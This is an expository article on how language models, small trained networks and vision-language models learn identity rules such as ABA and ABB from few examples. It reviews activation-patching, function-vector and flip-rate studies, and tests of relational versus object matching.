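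## What language models compute after one example

Anyone can download the weights of an open language model, record its internal activity while it answers, and see how changing that activity affects the answer. This can help explain why a model failed, which a low score alone doesn't show. The model may have no mechanism for handling the relation, or it may have the right one but use it too weakly.

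### Copying activity between prompts

The main method is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two prompts and replaces part of its internal activity in one run with the corresponding part from the other. If the answer changes, the copied activity carried information that the answer depends on.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had two examples made of random tokens such as "iac" and "ptest". With syllables instead, an ABA prompt would be "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe ?". The matching ABB prompt would reorder the same syllables as "ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo ?". The answer to both prompts is "wo", and the examples in both end in "ga" and "li".

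Suppose the researcher copies activity from the ABB run into the ABA run at the two positions where the examples end. If that activity encodes only the syllables "ga" and "li", the model's answer shouldn't change, because both prompts have these syllables there. If it encodes which earlier syllable "ga" repeats, the model now has the signal for ABB and should answer "fe". That answer couldn't have been copied from the ABB run, because "fe" is wrong for both original prompts.

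The size of the effect is

s = [L\*(fe) − L\*(wo)] − [L(fe) − L(wo)]

where L is the score that the model gives to a possible next token, and L\* is that score after the copying. If "wo" leads "fe" by 3 points before the copying and trails it by 1 afterwards, s is 4.

A second kind of prompt pair identifies activity that represents a particular token. Both follow ABA, but one ends in "wo fe ?" and the other in "fe wo ?", so the rule stays the same and the answer changes.

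### From "ga ti ga" to "wo"

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in all. When Yang and colleagues patched them one at a time, only a small share had a clear effect. These heads formed three groups, which would handle the ABA prompt like this:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads work at the end of each example. They match the second "ga" with the first and collect the first one's position in the example, largely without its identity, much as the Abstractor does by design. The second "ga" now has the label A, and so does the second "li".
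2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the whole prompt. They attend to the ends of both examples, where the label is A, and predict A for the missing syllable.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads use A to select the syllable in the query with that label, which is "wo", and copy it to the output.

In an ABB prompt, the first stage matches the third syllable with the second and labels it B, so the last stage selects "fe".

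The third step requires "wo" to have the label A already, although nothing in the query repeats yet. Yang and colleagues assume the model attaches such labels the same way earlier researchers found for facts about people and things. Their measurements offer some support, since the vectors that retrieval heads match against at "wo" and "fe" contain information about roles.

The rest of the account has better evidence. The patching effects appear at the positions and in the order of depth that it predicts. The attention patterns mostly fit too. The abstraction heads attend from the end of an ABA example to its first item, and from the end of an ABB example to its second. This pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first, so the model seems to process an example better after seeing another.

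Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest patching effects. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off heads with small effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same drop.

To find out what the heads' outputs represent, the researchers compared them across prompts. If a head represents labels, its outputs should be similar whenever the label is the same, whatever the token. For the induction heads, the observed similarities correlated at 0.69 with this prediction and 0.03 with the corresponding prediction for tokens. For the retrieval heads, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.35. For the abstraction heads, they were 0.56 and 0.24, so these heads' outputs retain some information about the particular tokens. Even so, a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using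 the outputs of abstraction or induction heads was over 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens.

The middle stage differs from the ordinary induction heads that researchers had already found in transformers. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it, which doesn't help with "wo fe ?" because neither syllable has occurred before. Across all the heads in the model, scores for ordinary induction were almost unrelated to scores for the middle stage's function (a correlation of 0.11).

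Yang and colleagues think these results could resolve the dispute that Marcus began. They argue that a network succeeds at such tasks by developing machinery for variables, which doesn't need to be built in. "Variable" may overstate what they found. With only two rules, the label only has to distinguish two cases, and A means no more than "the first item of the example". The mechanism could simply identify which column the repeated item came from and copy from the same column of the query. That is still a relation in the sense that matters here, because it works whatever the items are.

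Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in the other Llama model they tested and in all the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which were nearly perfect with ten examples. Four versions of GPT-2 did poorly. They had induction and retrieval heads, but very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Yang and colleagues suggest that the full mechanism may need a larger model or more training data, while Li and Webb attribute it mainly to the variety of the training data.

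### One example compared with ten

Llama 3.1 70B gets 95% of these problems right with two examples, so Yang and colleagues mainly studied the mechanism where it works well. Wessel looked at what happens when a model mostly fails, using Gemma 2-2B, which gets 17% of ABA queries right after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten.

Wessel found little sign that more examples help by recruiting new heads, switching on a whole stage or changing the model's strategy. She ranked the heads in each stage by their patching effects after one, two, four and ten examples. From each number of examples to the next, at least four of the top five heads stayed the same in both the induction and retrieval stages, and at least three did in the abstraction stage. Two random sets of five heads would share 0.12 heads on average.

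The effects grew much larger with more examples. On ABB, the leading induction head's score rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. It rose most between two and four examples, where accuracy also improved most. Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The rankings in Qwen 3-4B were less stable, mainly because the leading heads changed places.

These measurements come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, which were a small minority for Gemma with one ABA example. They therefore don't show directly what the heads were doing when the model failed.

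In her next experiment, Wessel included the failures. She copied activity from a run with ten examples into a run with only the last of those examples and the same query. Copying the activity of all three groups of heads raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. The table shows per cent accuracy after one example, according to which heads' activity she copied.

| Heads copied | Gemma 2-2B, ABA | Gemma 2-2B, ABB | Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | Qwen 3-4B, ABA | Qwen 3-4B, ABB |
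|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| Abstraction | 19.5 | 57.5 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 72.5 |
| Induction | 70.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Induction, different tokens | 54.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 56.0 | 68.5 |
| Retrieval | 67.0 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| All three | 87.5 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Random heads | 9.0 | 47.0 | 66.5 | 72.5 | 30.0 | 59.5 |

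The 88% is probably an overestimate. Both runs end in the same query, so the retrieval heads in the ten-example run already encode the answer, and copying their activity can transfer it to the other run. Wessel argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because the score would then have reached 99%, and because copying the retrieval heads alone gave only 67%. But the score could also fall short of 99% if the answer was copied incompletely.

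The control with different tokens is more convincing, because the ten-example run followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the one-example prompt and so couldn't supply the answer. Copying only the induction heads' activity from such a run still raised Gemma's score on ABA from 17% to 54%.

The abstraction row suggests that the models have different weak points. Strengthening the first stage alone helped a lot in Llama and Qwen but made almost no difference in Gemma. Llama and Qwen therefore seem to register the repetition too weakly after one example.

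Wessel also removed the examples, leaving only a query such as "wo fe ?". The abstraction heads then had no examples to work on, so she copied the activity of the other two groups, which make up 16 of the 208 heads in Gemma. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 56% in Gemma, from 2.5% to 72% in Llama and from 0% to 44% in Qwen. Accuracy on ABB rose from 8% to 73% in Gemma, from 1% to 85% in Llama and from 2.5% to 85% in Qwen. The same query produced "wo" or "fe" depending on which rule the ten examples behind the copied activity had followed. Copying activity from random heads had little effect.

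### Adding the rule as a vector

A function vector is a list of numbers that can replace the examples in a prompt. To make one, researchers find the attention heads whose activity most affects the answer, average each head's output over many prompts for the same task and add up the averages. They then add this vector to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples. In an illustration from Opiełka and colleagues, a function vector for antonyms makes a model answer "fast:" with "slow".

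In Llama 3.1 70B, the heads that produce function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the heads' scores for the two roles. To test the connection, Wessel made one vector for ABA and one for ABB from Gemma's ten-example runs, then added them to prompts with no example. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Random vectors of the same length brought accuracy to almost zero.

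Each vector is an average over prompts with many different tokens, so it can't contain the answer to a particular query, and the model still has to find it. When Wessel switched off the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB. Switching off the induction heads reduced accuracy to 65% on ABA and made no difference on ABB, so the vector can largely replace the induction heads' output.

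Wessel had to multiply the vectors by 25 to get these results. At its original strength, the ABA vector raised accuracy only to 2%. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's later stages can apply the rule when given a strong enough signal, though the model never receives quite this kind of signal in normal use.

### What a low score can mean

A low score after one example is weak evidence that a model lacks a mechanism for the relation. Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-4B and Gemma 2-2B all have the same three stages, but after one example of ABA they score 60%, 27% and 17%. With ten examples, Gemma and Llama get nearly everything right. For these models, the one-example score mostly measures how strongly a single example drives a mechanism the model already has.

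A weak response to one example can be sensible for a model trained to predict ordinary text, where one example is little evidence that the next three tokens will follow the same pattern. More examples make it less likely that the pattern is a coincidence.

Some low scores reflect a missing part, as GPT-2's lack of abstraction heads suggests. A low score alone isn't enough to tell GPT-2's problem from Gemma's. Testing with more examples helps, and so does patching. But patching in activity from a ten-example run gives the model the rule. If the model then answers correctly, that shows its later stages work, but not that it had worked out the rule from one example and failed to use it.

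### Signs that the abstraction is partial

In Llama 3.1-8B, activity from the induction heads worked equally well whether or not it came from a prompt with the same tokens. Changing the tokens weakened the effect in the other two models. On ABA with one example, Gemma kept 69% of the improvement and Qwen 52%. Their induction heads therefore seem to encode both the rule and something specific to the tokens. Yang and colleagues likewise say their mechanism may only approximate symbol processing, and note that people also reason better about some contents than others.

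Changing the format of the question has a larger effect than changing the tokens. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, including antonyms and cause and effect, in two Llama and two Qwen models. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vectors from open questions and from multiple-choice questions were almost at right angles, so they had very little in common.

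The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The two methods had at most four of their top 20 heads in common.

One experiment compared function vectors with concept vectors on prompts that mixed English antonyms with translations into French. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B would normally continue with the French translation. An antonym function vector extracted from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French questions favoured the beginnings of French words instead, and one from multiple-choice questions favoured an opening bracket. Concept vectors from the same three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively.

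Concept vectors are thus more abstract than function vectors, but they have less influence on the answer. In an earlier study by Opiełka and colleagues, adding a concept vector to a prompt with no examples gave Llama 3.1 70B an accuracy of 2%, while adding a function vector gave 58%. The heads that most influence the answer therefore seem to be the less abstract ones, which include most of Yang and colleagues' induction heads. The two groups' findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues varied the tokens, while Opiełka and colleagues varied the format. But the identity-rule prompts in Yang's and Wessel's experiments all had the same layout, so it is unclear whether the models would still compute the label A if the prompts were multiple choice.

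In the earlier study, the concept vectors still grouped prompts by surface format after one example, and began to group them by relation only after two. So a model may represent the relation less well after one example, in addition to any difficulty in using it. But the vectors sometimes represented the right relation even when the model gave a wrong answer.

Opiełka and colleagues found no concept vector for "next" and "previous". They compared ordinary lists, such as the days of the week, with rows in which the model had to pick the item before or after a marker. The best attention head's outputs correlated at 0.16 with the pattern expected for a shared concept, compared with 0.75 for the word relations. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the marker questions correctly, so it must have handled them in some other way.

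This way of handling "next" did not carry over to scrambled alphabets. On Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles with one example, the model scored 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters moved, 5% with five moved and 0% with ten or twenty moved. The scores seem to come from only 20 puzzles per alphabet, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is clear. Opiełka and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a shared concept of "next". They acknowledge that their method detects only linear representations, so the model might represent "next" nonlinearly.

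Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found their three stages on letter strings in the same model. Wessel found them in Gemma, where the leading induction and retrieval heads were the same as for identity rules. But both studies used the ordinary alphabet, and their two rules differed in which letter changed as well as in the direction of the step. The "next" rule changed the last letter ("i j k" to "i j l"), and the "previous" rule changed the first ("j k l" to "i k l"). Heads that distinguish these rules may therefore encode only which letter changes.

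## Small networks trained on one example and a query

Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems, varying the architecture and the training data separately to find out which gives rise to symbol abstraction heads. They conclude that varied data causes such mechanisms to emerge, and that the special features of the transformer aren't necessary. Their evidence about data is stronger than their evidence about architecture.

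A typical prompt is "ga ti ga wo fe", with no separator between the example and the query. Every prompt uses four different tokens drawn at random, and both rules are equally common, so the rule normally can't be inferred from any single token. The standard network is a transformer with the layout of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and about 90 million weights.

This transformer learned only some of the types of heads that Yang and colleagues had found in language models. Three heads in an early layer work as symbol abstraction heads, but symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads did not appear. Instead, the network holds both query tokens at the last position and gradually rearranges its representation of them until the right one is in the form the output layer reads.

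Li and Webb traced this rearrangement using queries that always contained the same two tokens, such as "wo" and "fe", in either order. They trained a classifier on the network's activity in ABA runs, where the first token is also the answer, so the classifier could be tracking either the token order or the answer. They then applied it to ABB runs, where the second token is the answer. The classifier always tracked the token order in the first five layers and the answer from the eighth layer on. They suspect that the missing heads would need more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their results therefore bear mainly on how a network gets the rule from the example, and less on how language models apply it.

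### How the flip rate works

A network can answer correctly without having a general code for the rule. The flip rate tests for such a code by changing the rule inside the network while keeping the prompt the same.

Take "ga ti ga wo fe", where the right answer is "wo". The third token shows whether the example follows ABA or ABB. Beforehand, the researchers record the network's activity at this position in 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts, and average each set to get m_ABA and m_ABB. When the network processes the test prompt, they change its activity h at the second "ga" to

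h′ = h − m_ABA + m_ABB

They do this at every layer, using that layer's own averages. A prompt counts as flipped if the network now answers "fe", as ABB would require, but not if it still answers "wo" or gives an unrelated token. The flip rate is the percentage of about 400 test prompts that flip.

The two sets of prompts contain the same tokens. If "ga ti ga" and "ti ga ti" are in the ABA set, then "ga ti ti" and "ti ga ga" are in the ABB set. Each set ends in "ga" as often as in "ti", so the identities of the tokens largely cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is whatever distinguishes the rules in the same way across many tokens. This difference can't contain the answer "fe", because the averages come from other prompts.

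A high flip rate is good evidence that the network responds to a general signal for the rule, but it doesn't show how strong that signal normally is. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so the changes probably build up from layer to layer and may end up stronger than the network's own signal. A low flip rate is harder to interpret because the network might not use the relation at all, or it might compare the tokens at another position or in a code that differs from token to token.

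### More varied training data

Li and Webb varied the data in four ways. The table compares the least varied training with training that gave a high flip rate.

| What they varied | Least varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
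| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The number of training prompts is the least informative of the four factors, because networks trained on too few prompts memorised them and found no solution that worked on new ones. Many of the test tokens had probably also never appeared in training, since 200 prompts of four tokens each can contain at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary. With 100,000 prompts, each token appears in about 40 of them.

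The vocabulary experiment is more useful because the networks succeeded even with few tokens. With a vocabulary of 100, they reached 95% accuracy on new prompts while only 5% of prompts flipped. Li and Webb think these networks relied on simple statistics about single tokens. Such statistics can't fully explain the result, because any token could fill either role in this experiment, so they carry no information about the rule. The network must have compared the tokens somehow. It may have learned a separate match for each token, such as a unit that responds to "ga" in both first and third place. Learning 100 such matches is feasible, but with 10,000 tokens, a general comparison would take much less learning. A network with separate matches could solve new combinations of familiar tokens without having learned a relation that holds for any items.

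Adding rules has a large effect, but the cause is less certain. The two-rule condition uses the usual ABA and ABB, while the ten rules are patterns of five items, such as ABABA, ABCCC and AABBA. The networks with ten rules therefore also trained on longer patterns, some with three different items. Any of these differences might have made a general code more useful.

### Familiar tokens in swapped roles

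The last row of the table covers what Li and Webb call role-token bias, the share of the vocabulary that fills only one role during training. At 100%, half the tokens appear only in role A and the other half only in role B. The network can then take a shortcut by choosing which query token to copy based on the type of the example's last token.

The reversed-role test can reveal this shortcut because it keeps the rules but swaps the two groups of tokens. Ordinary test prompts can't reveal it, and accuracy on them was near the maximum at every level of bias. Transformers trained with 100 tokens and full bias failed the reversed-role test, while the same kind of network trained without bias did well.

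Transformers with a large vocabulary passed the reversed-role test at every level of bias, even when each token had filled only one role in training. In that case the shortcut fitted every training prompt as well as the rule did, but the networks still generalised by the rule, so the larger vocabulary had changed their inductive bias. A likely reason is that the shortcut requires learning the type of every token, which takes much longer with 10,000 tokens than with 100, while comparing tokens is no harder.

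The fall in the flip rate from 98% to near 0% seems to come from networks with the small vocabulary. Li and Webb measured the low figure on reversed-role prompts, where a network that followed the shortcut would already give the opposite rule's answer. That answer would count as a flip even if the intervention had no effect. A rate near 0% therefore means that the networks gave some other answer after the intervention, so it is not direct evidence of the shortcut. Their failure on the reversed-role test is clearer evidence that they had not learned the rule.

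### A late change of strategy

The flip rates for different vocabularies are from when the networks first reached 95% accuracy. When Li and Webb kept training the networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, so a small vocabulary delays the general code but doesn't prevent it. With 50 tokens, the flip rate was 0% when accuracy levelled off and rose only after about 6.5 times as much training.

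The change resembles grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to generalise. Here, however, the network could already solve new prompts before the change, so the change did not show up in its ordinary accuracy. Two networks, or one network at different times, can therefore have the same accuracy but different solutions.

A much smaller transformer, also trained with 50 tokens, skipped the early statistical solution. It had two layers, two heads per layer and about half a million weights. It took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to hold that solution.

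This result complicates their conclusion that data matters and architecture doesn't. With the same 50 tokens, shrinking the network raised the flip rate from 0% to 96%, about as much as enlarging the vocabulary did. They were asking about special features of the transformer, such as attention, rather than size, but size is still a property of the network and not of its training data.

### Without the transformer's special features

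To test those features, Li and Webb altered the transformer in three ways and trained each version with 10,000 tokens:

- One version had separate fully connected weights for each position in the prompt. Its flip rate was 100%.
- Another used the same learned weights to compute the search, matching and content vectors. Its flip rate was also 100%.
- The third compared tokens with a small learned network instead of an inner product. Its flip rate averaged about 90% and varied more between runs.

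None of these features is therefore necessary, at least when the data are this varied, but each version lost only one of them and kept most of the others. For example, the version with separate weights for each position still shared its attention weights and embeddings. Using one set of weights for the search and matching vectors may even make repetition easier to detect, since Kerg and colleagues' networks were worse at judging sameness when the two sides of a comparison had different weights.

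The more radical test used an MLP, which has no attention. It turns each token into a code of 64 numbers, joins the codes end to end and passes them through four blocks of fully connected layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. The data also affected its accuracy much as it did the transformer's. With 100 tokens, accuracy on the reversed-role test fell as the bias increased, but with 10,000 tokens it was perfect at every level of bias.

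The MLP kept one helpful kind of sharing that Marcus's digit network lacked. A token has the same code in every position, and the output layer reuses these codes to choose the answer. To answer "wo", the network only has to get the code for "wo" into the part of its last layer that the output layer uses.

The flip rate measures something slightly different in the MLP than in the transformer. A transformer keeps separate activity for each position, so the researchers could change only the activity at the third token. The MLP mixes all the positions, so they had to change its whole hidden layer. The result shows that the MLP has a general signal for the rule, but it doesn't show that the signal arises where the example ends. Li and Webb acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the MLP carries out the task.

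Li and Webb measured these flip rates at the end of training, which also makes the architectures look more alike because any late change of strategy would already have happened. They tested the altered transformers only with the large vocabulary, and with data this varied, nearly every network reached the maximum. Some of the altered transformers might have done better or worse than the standard one with 50 or 100 tokens, or earlier in training.

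The transformer learned in fewer steps, reaching its highest accuracy after about 20,000, while the MLP needed about 40,000. At 24 prompts per step, that is roughly half a million prompts for the transformer and a million for the MLP. But training the MLP probably took less computation, because it has only 17 million weights and uses them once per prompt, while the transformer applies most of its 94 million at each of the five positions. This would fit Tong and Pehlevan's earlier finding that MLPs outperform transformers on some relational tasks when both get the same amount of computation.

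A second task gave similar results. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", the word that follows the first "Bob". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens in new pairs, so the network could not have memorized the answers. The researchers replaced the average signal for "second pair" at the final token with the one for "first pair" and counted how often the answer changed to the word from the first pair ("friendly" in this example). It changed 100% of the time in both a transformer and an MLP. The rate fell to 44% when each token could serve only as a name or only as a description in training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies.

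### Why the MLP theorem still holds

An MLP's success in learning ABA and ABB is compatible with the theorem that MLPs fail on unseen symbols, because the two results concern different kinds of novelty.

Li and Webb drew their test tokens from the same vocabulary as their training tokens. They trained the MLP on five million prompts, each with four of the 10,000 tokens, so each token appears in about 2,000 prompts and is the right answer in about 500 of them. The test prompts combine tokens in new ways or put them in new roles, but every token appeared in training, and the theorem does not cover that case.

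The theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues also assumes one-hot inputs, whereas this MLP has a shared embedding. The table shows what each result covers.

| MLP experiment or proof | Input code | What is new in the test | Form of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | One-hot | Unseen symbols | A number | Training can't succeed reliably |
| Tong and Pehlevan, 2024 | Shared embedding | Unseen symbols | Same or different | Almost perfect with about 2,000 training symbols |
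| Li and Webb, ordinary test | Shared embedding | Combinations of familiar symbols | A symbol | Learned fully with 10,000 symbols |
| Li and Webb, reversed-role test | Shared embedding | Roles of familiar symbols | A symbol | Perfect with 10,000 symbols, worse with 100 and strong bias |

MLPs can also judge whether two unseen symbols are the same when the match isn't exact. Tong and Pehlevan (2025) added random noise to both symbols, so that even a "same" pair differed slightly. Given enough training symbols, a richly trained MLP judged unseen pairs as accurately as the best possible method based on how the symbols and noise were generated. An ideal method based on the assumption that every symbol came from the training set did worse, so the MLP was doing more than comparing new symbols with memorised ones.

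No test in the table requires an MLP to produce a symbol it has never seen. Both the MLP and the standard transformer of Li and Webb would probably fail such a test much as Lazić and colleagues' transformers did, since they too use one set of codes for input and output. After training on millions of prompts, no token was as new to these networks as "ga" and "wo" are to an infant.

### Recurrent networks and the habit of memorising

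An influential earlier study, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), had found that both data and architecture matter. (Chan also led the study with the BX query.) The networks saw eight pictures of handwritten characters, each with a label, and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or find a matching character among the eight and copy its label.

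The test used two new characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1, with four examples of each. The network could get the labels only from the input, and guessing would score 50%. Although it used more than one example, the test shows whether a network relies on information stored in its weights or on the examples in its input.

Transformers learned to use the input only when many training sequences were "bursty" and the training data contained many different characters. In a bursty sequence, the character in the query has already appeared three times, much as a rare word tends to recur within one article. Performance improved as Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and again when they rotated and flipped the pictures to get 12,800. Giving each character several possible labels also helped, as did using more varied pictures of it. All these changes make memorising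 harder or less useful, as a larger vocabulary does in the ABA task.

Some of these networks began by using the input and later relied more on memory, the opposite of the change in Li and Webb's networks. The fixed labels probably explain this, because a network that has memorised them no longer needs the examples. Networks kept both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in English. They memorised the common characters and still used the input for new ones.

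The evidence that architecture matters came from recurrent networks. Chan and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM on the same data, with the same number of layers and weights as the transformer. Neither scored above chance on the new characters in any of the many settings the researchers tried.

A larger search contradicted that result. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the picture task with a wide range of architectures and 1,512 training runs. On average, their three recurrent networks still failed, but in the best runs all three learned to use the input when at least 90% of the training sequences were bursty. Lee and colleagues attribute this to luck in the choice of settings. Recurrent networks can therefore learn the task, but a researcher who tries only a few settings will probably conclude that they can't.

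Architecture still had a large effect on how reliably networks learned to use the input. When half the sequences were bursty, a transformer with the Llama 2 design had a strong bias toward using the input, but one with the GPT-2 design did not, so attention was not enough to produce the bias. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two transformers differed because their designs represent position differently. Attention was not necessary either, since Hyena, which has none, showed the same bias as the Llama design. RetNet, another alternative to the transformer, learned to use the input in only 2 of 108 runs.

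MLPs respond to variety in a similar way. In 2024, Tong and Pehlevan tested them on a version of the task that replaced pictures with labelled points drawn from clusters with fixed labels. Both MLPs and transformers memorised the labels when there were few clusters and used the examples in the input when there were many. The MLPs needed somewhat more clusters than the transformers before they switched.

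Input length can matter more. In another task, each prompt gave pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a new linear formula, and the network had to predict the output for one more input. With short prompts and enough computation, MLPs and transformers were both nearly as accurate as the best possible method. As the prompts got longer, the transformers stayed close to that method's accuracy, but the MLPs soon did little better than always answering zero. Li and Webb's prompts have only five tokens, which may be why the lack of attention hurt their MLP so little.

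## Object match or relational match in vision-language models

An ABA problem has one intended answer, and a network can miss it for many reasons. Minegishi and colleagues instead had vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, choose between two answers that each make some sense. One answer keeps the relation but changes the objects, and the other keeps the objects but changes the relation.

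### Two samples and two candidates

The prompt contains two sample pictures, each labelled "a XXX", followed by Image A and Image B. The model has to choose which of these two is also a XXX. Each sample contains three objects of the same shape, whose colours and sizes follow patterns such as ABA or ABB.

When the pattern involves only size, the first sample might be a small, a large and a small circle, and the second a medium, a small and a medium triangle. Both follow the pattern ABA. The relational match could be a large, a medium and a large square, which has the same pattern but a shape that neither sample used. The object match could be a small circle, a small triangle and a medium triangle. All three objects come from the samples, but their sizes follow AAB.

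In the prompt, "XXX" could name a kind of object, as "triangle" does, or an arrangement, as "pair" does. A model that chooses the familiar objects has not made a logical mistake, so the share of relational choices measures a preference.

However, the two samples favour the relation. After a single sample, "XXX" could mean circles, or small things, or the pattern small-large-small. The second sample rules out most of these meanings, because it uses a different shape and so shares no objects with the first. To choose the object match, a model has to accept a meaning like "made of objects from either sample". Minegishi and colleagues don't explain why they used two samples, but narrowing down the meaning is the obvious benefit. The second sample also means that this isn't strictly a one-example test, and that the relational answer has better support than the word "preference" suggests.

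Models could also choose the relational match using a simpler cue, since it contains a single shape, as both samples do, while the object match mixes shapes. When the researchers rebuilt the object match from a single shape, the results for six models changed by less than two percentage points.

The colour and size patterns combine into 25 relations, which give 729 different trials. Each trial runs in both answer orders and uses a made-up name picked at random from five strings such as QQQ and ZZZ, so a model's bias toward one position or name can't decide the result.

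### Model size and written reasoning

When the models had to answer directly, GPT-5.4-mini chose the relational match 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43% of the time. More capable models from the same families, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose it every time, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate to 83% for GPT-5.4-mini and almost 100% for Haiku. In the written reasoning that Minegishi and colleagues inspected, the models described the pattern in the samples and then looked for it in the candidates.

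The table shows the percentage of relational choices for three families of open models, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
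| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| InternVL3 1B | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| InternVL3 2B | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3 14B | 54.1 | 90.6 |
| InternVL3 38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |

Larger models generally choose the relational match more often, but only the Gemma family shifts steadily from object matches to relational matches as size increases. The two smallest InternVL models have no clear preference, the 8B model prefers the object match, and the 38B model always chooses the relational match. Written reasoning helped the smaller Gemma models and the middle-sized InternVL models a lot, but it changed the Qwen scores by less than five points. All these models are transformers, so the broad architecture doesn't determine which match a model prefers.

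An average can also hide opposite preferences. Haiku chose the relational match in 99% of the trials where only the sizes varied within a picture, and in 63% of those where only the colours did. Its overall score of 43% implies that it did so in only about a third of the trials where both varied, so it usually matched by objects in these more complicated pictures.

### More objects, noise and equal number

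Minegishi and colleagues also varied the number of objects per picture from 2 to 20. InternVL3 14B's share of relational choices rose from 10% to 83%, and Gemma 4 E4B's rose from 53% to 80%. GPT-5.4-mini's share fell from about 48% with two objects to 23% with three, then rose to 67% with 20.

They suggest that a larger group makes the pattern more conspicuous and each object less so. Alternatively, the models might use a shortcut that animals can use with large arrays of icons, which is to match pictures by how varied they look. A row of 20 red objects looks very different from one with many colours, and a model could respond to that difference without comparing individual objects.

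Random variation in the objects' colours and sizes had the opposite effect. At the strongest setting, Gemma 4 26B fell from about 100% to 92%, Gemma 4 E4B from 75% to 50%, and InternVL3 8B from 25% to 10%. Part of this is unsurprising, because that much noise can make a "green" object look yellow and the colour pattern hard to see. But Gemma 4 E4B still fell from 78% to 69% in a stricter test that kept every object within its size category. Confusion alone doesn't explain InternVL3 8B's fall to 10% either, because a model that couldn't make out the pictures would move towards 50%.

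The strongest models fell below 100% when the relation was equal number. The samples might be three red squares and three blue triangles, which share only their number. The relational match is then three green circles, and the object match is five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Gemma 4 26B, which had been almost perfect on colour and size patterns, scored only 57%, while InternVL3 38B scored 98%.

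A perfect score on colour and size patterns therefore doesn't mean a model prefers relations in general. The lower scores could come from a stronger preference for familiar objects or from mistakes in counting, and the test doesn't separate the two.

### Objects early, relations late

To see how the models choose, Minegishi and colleagues recorded each layer's activity at the end of each of the four pictures and measured how similar this activity was between pictures. The object match should resemble the samples in a layer that organises pictures by their objects, while the relational match should resemble them in a layer that organises pictures by relation.

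In Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, the early layers grouped the pictures by object and the later layers grouped them by relation. The switch came about 45% of the way through the smaller model and 30% of the way through the larger one. More objects per picture strengthened the relational grouping in five of the six models tested, and noise weakened it in Gemma 4 E4B, in line with the models' choices.

Qwen3.5 0.8B grouped the pictures by objects at every depth, but it didn't choose the object match more often than the relational one. So how a model groups pictures doesn't by itself determine which match it chooses.

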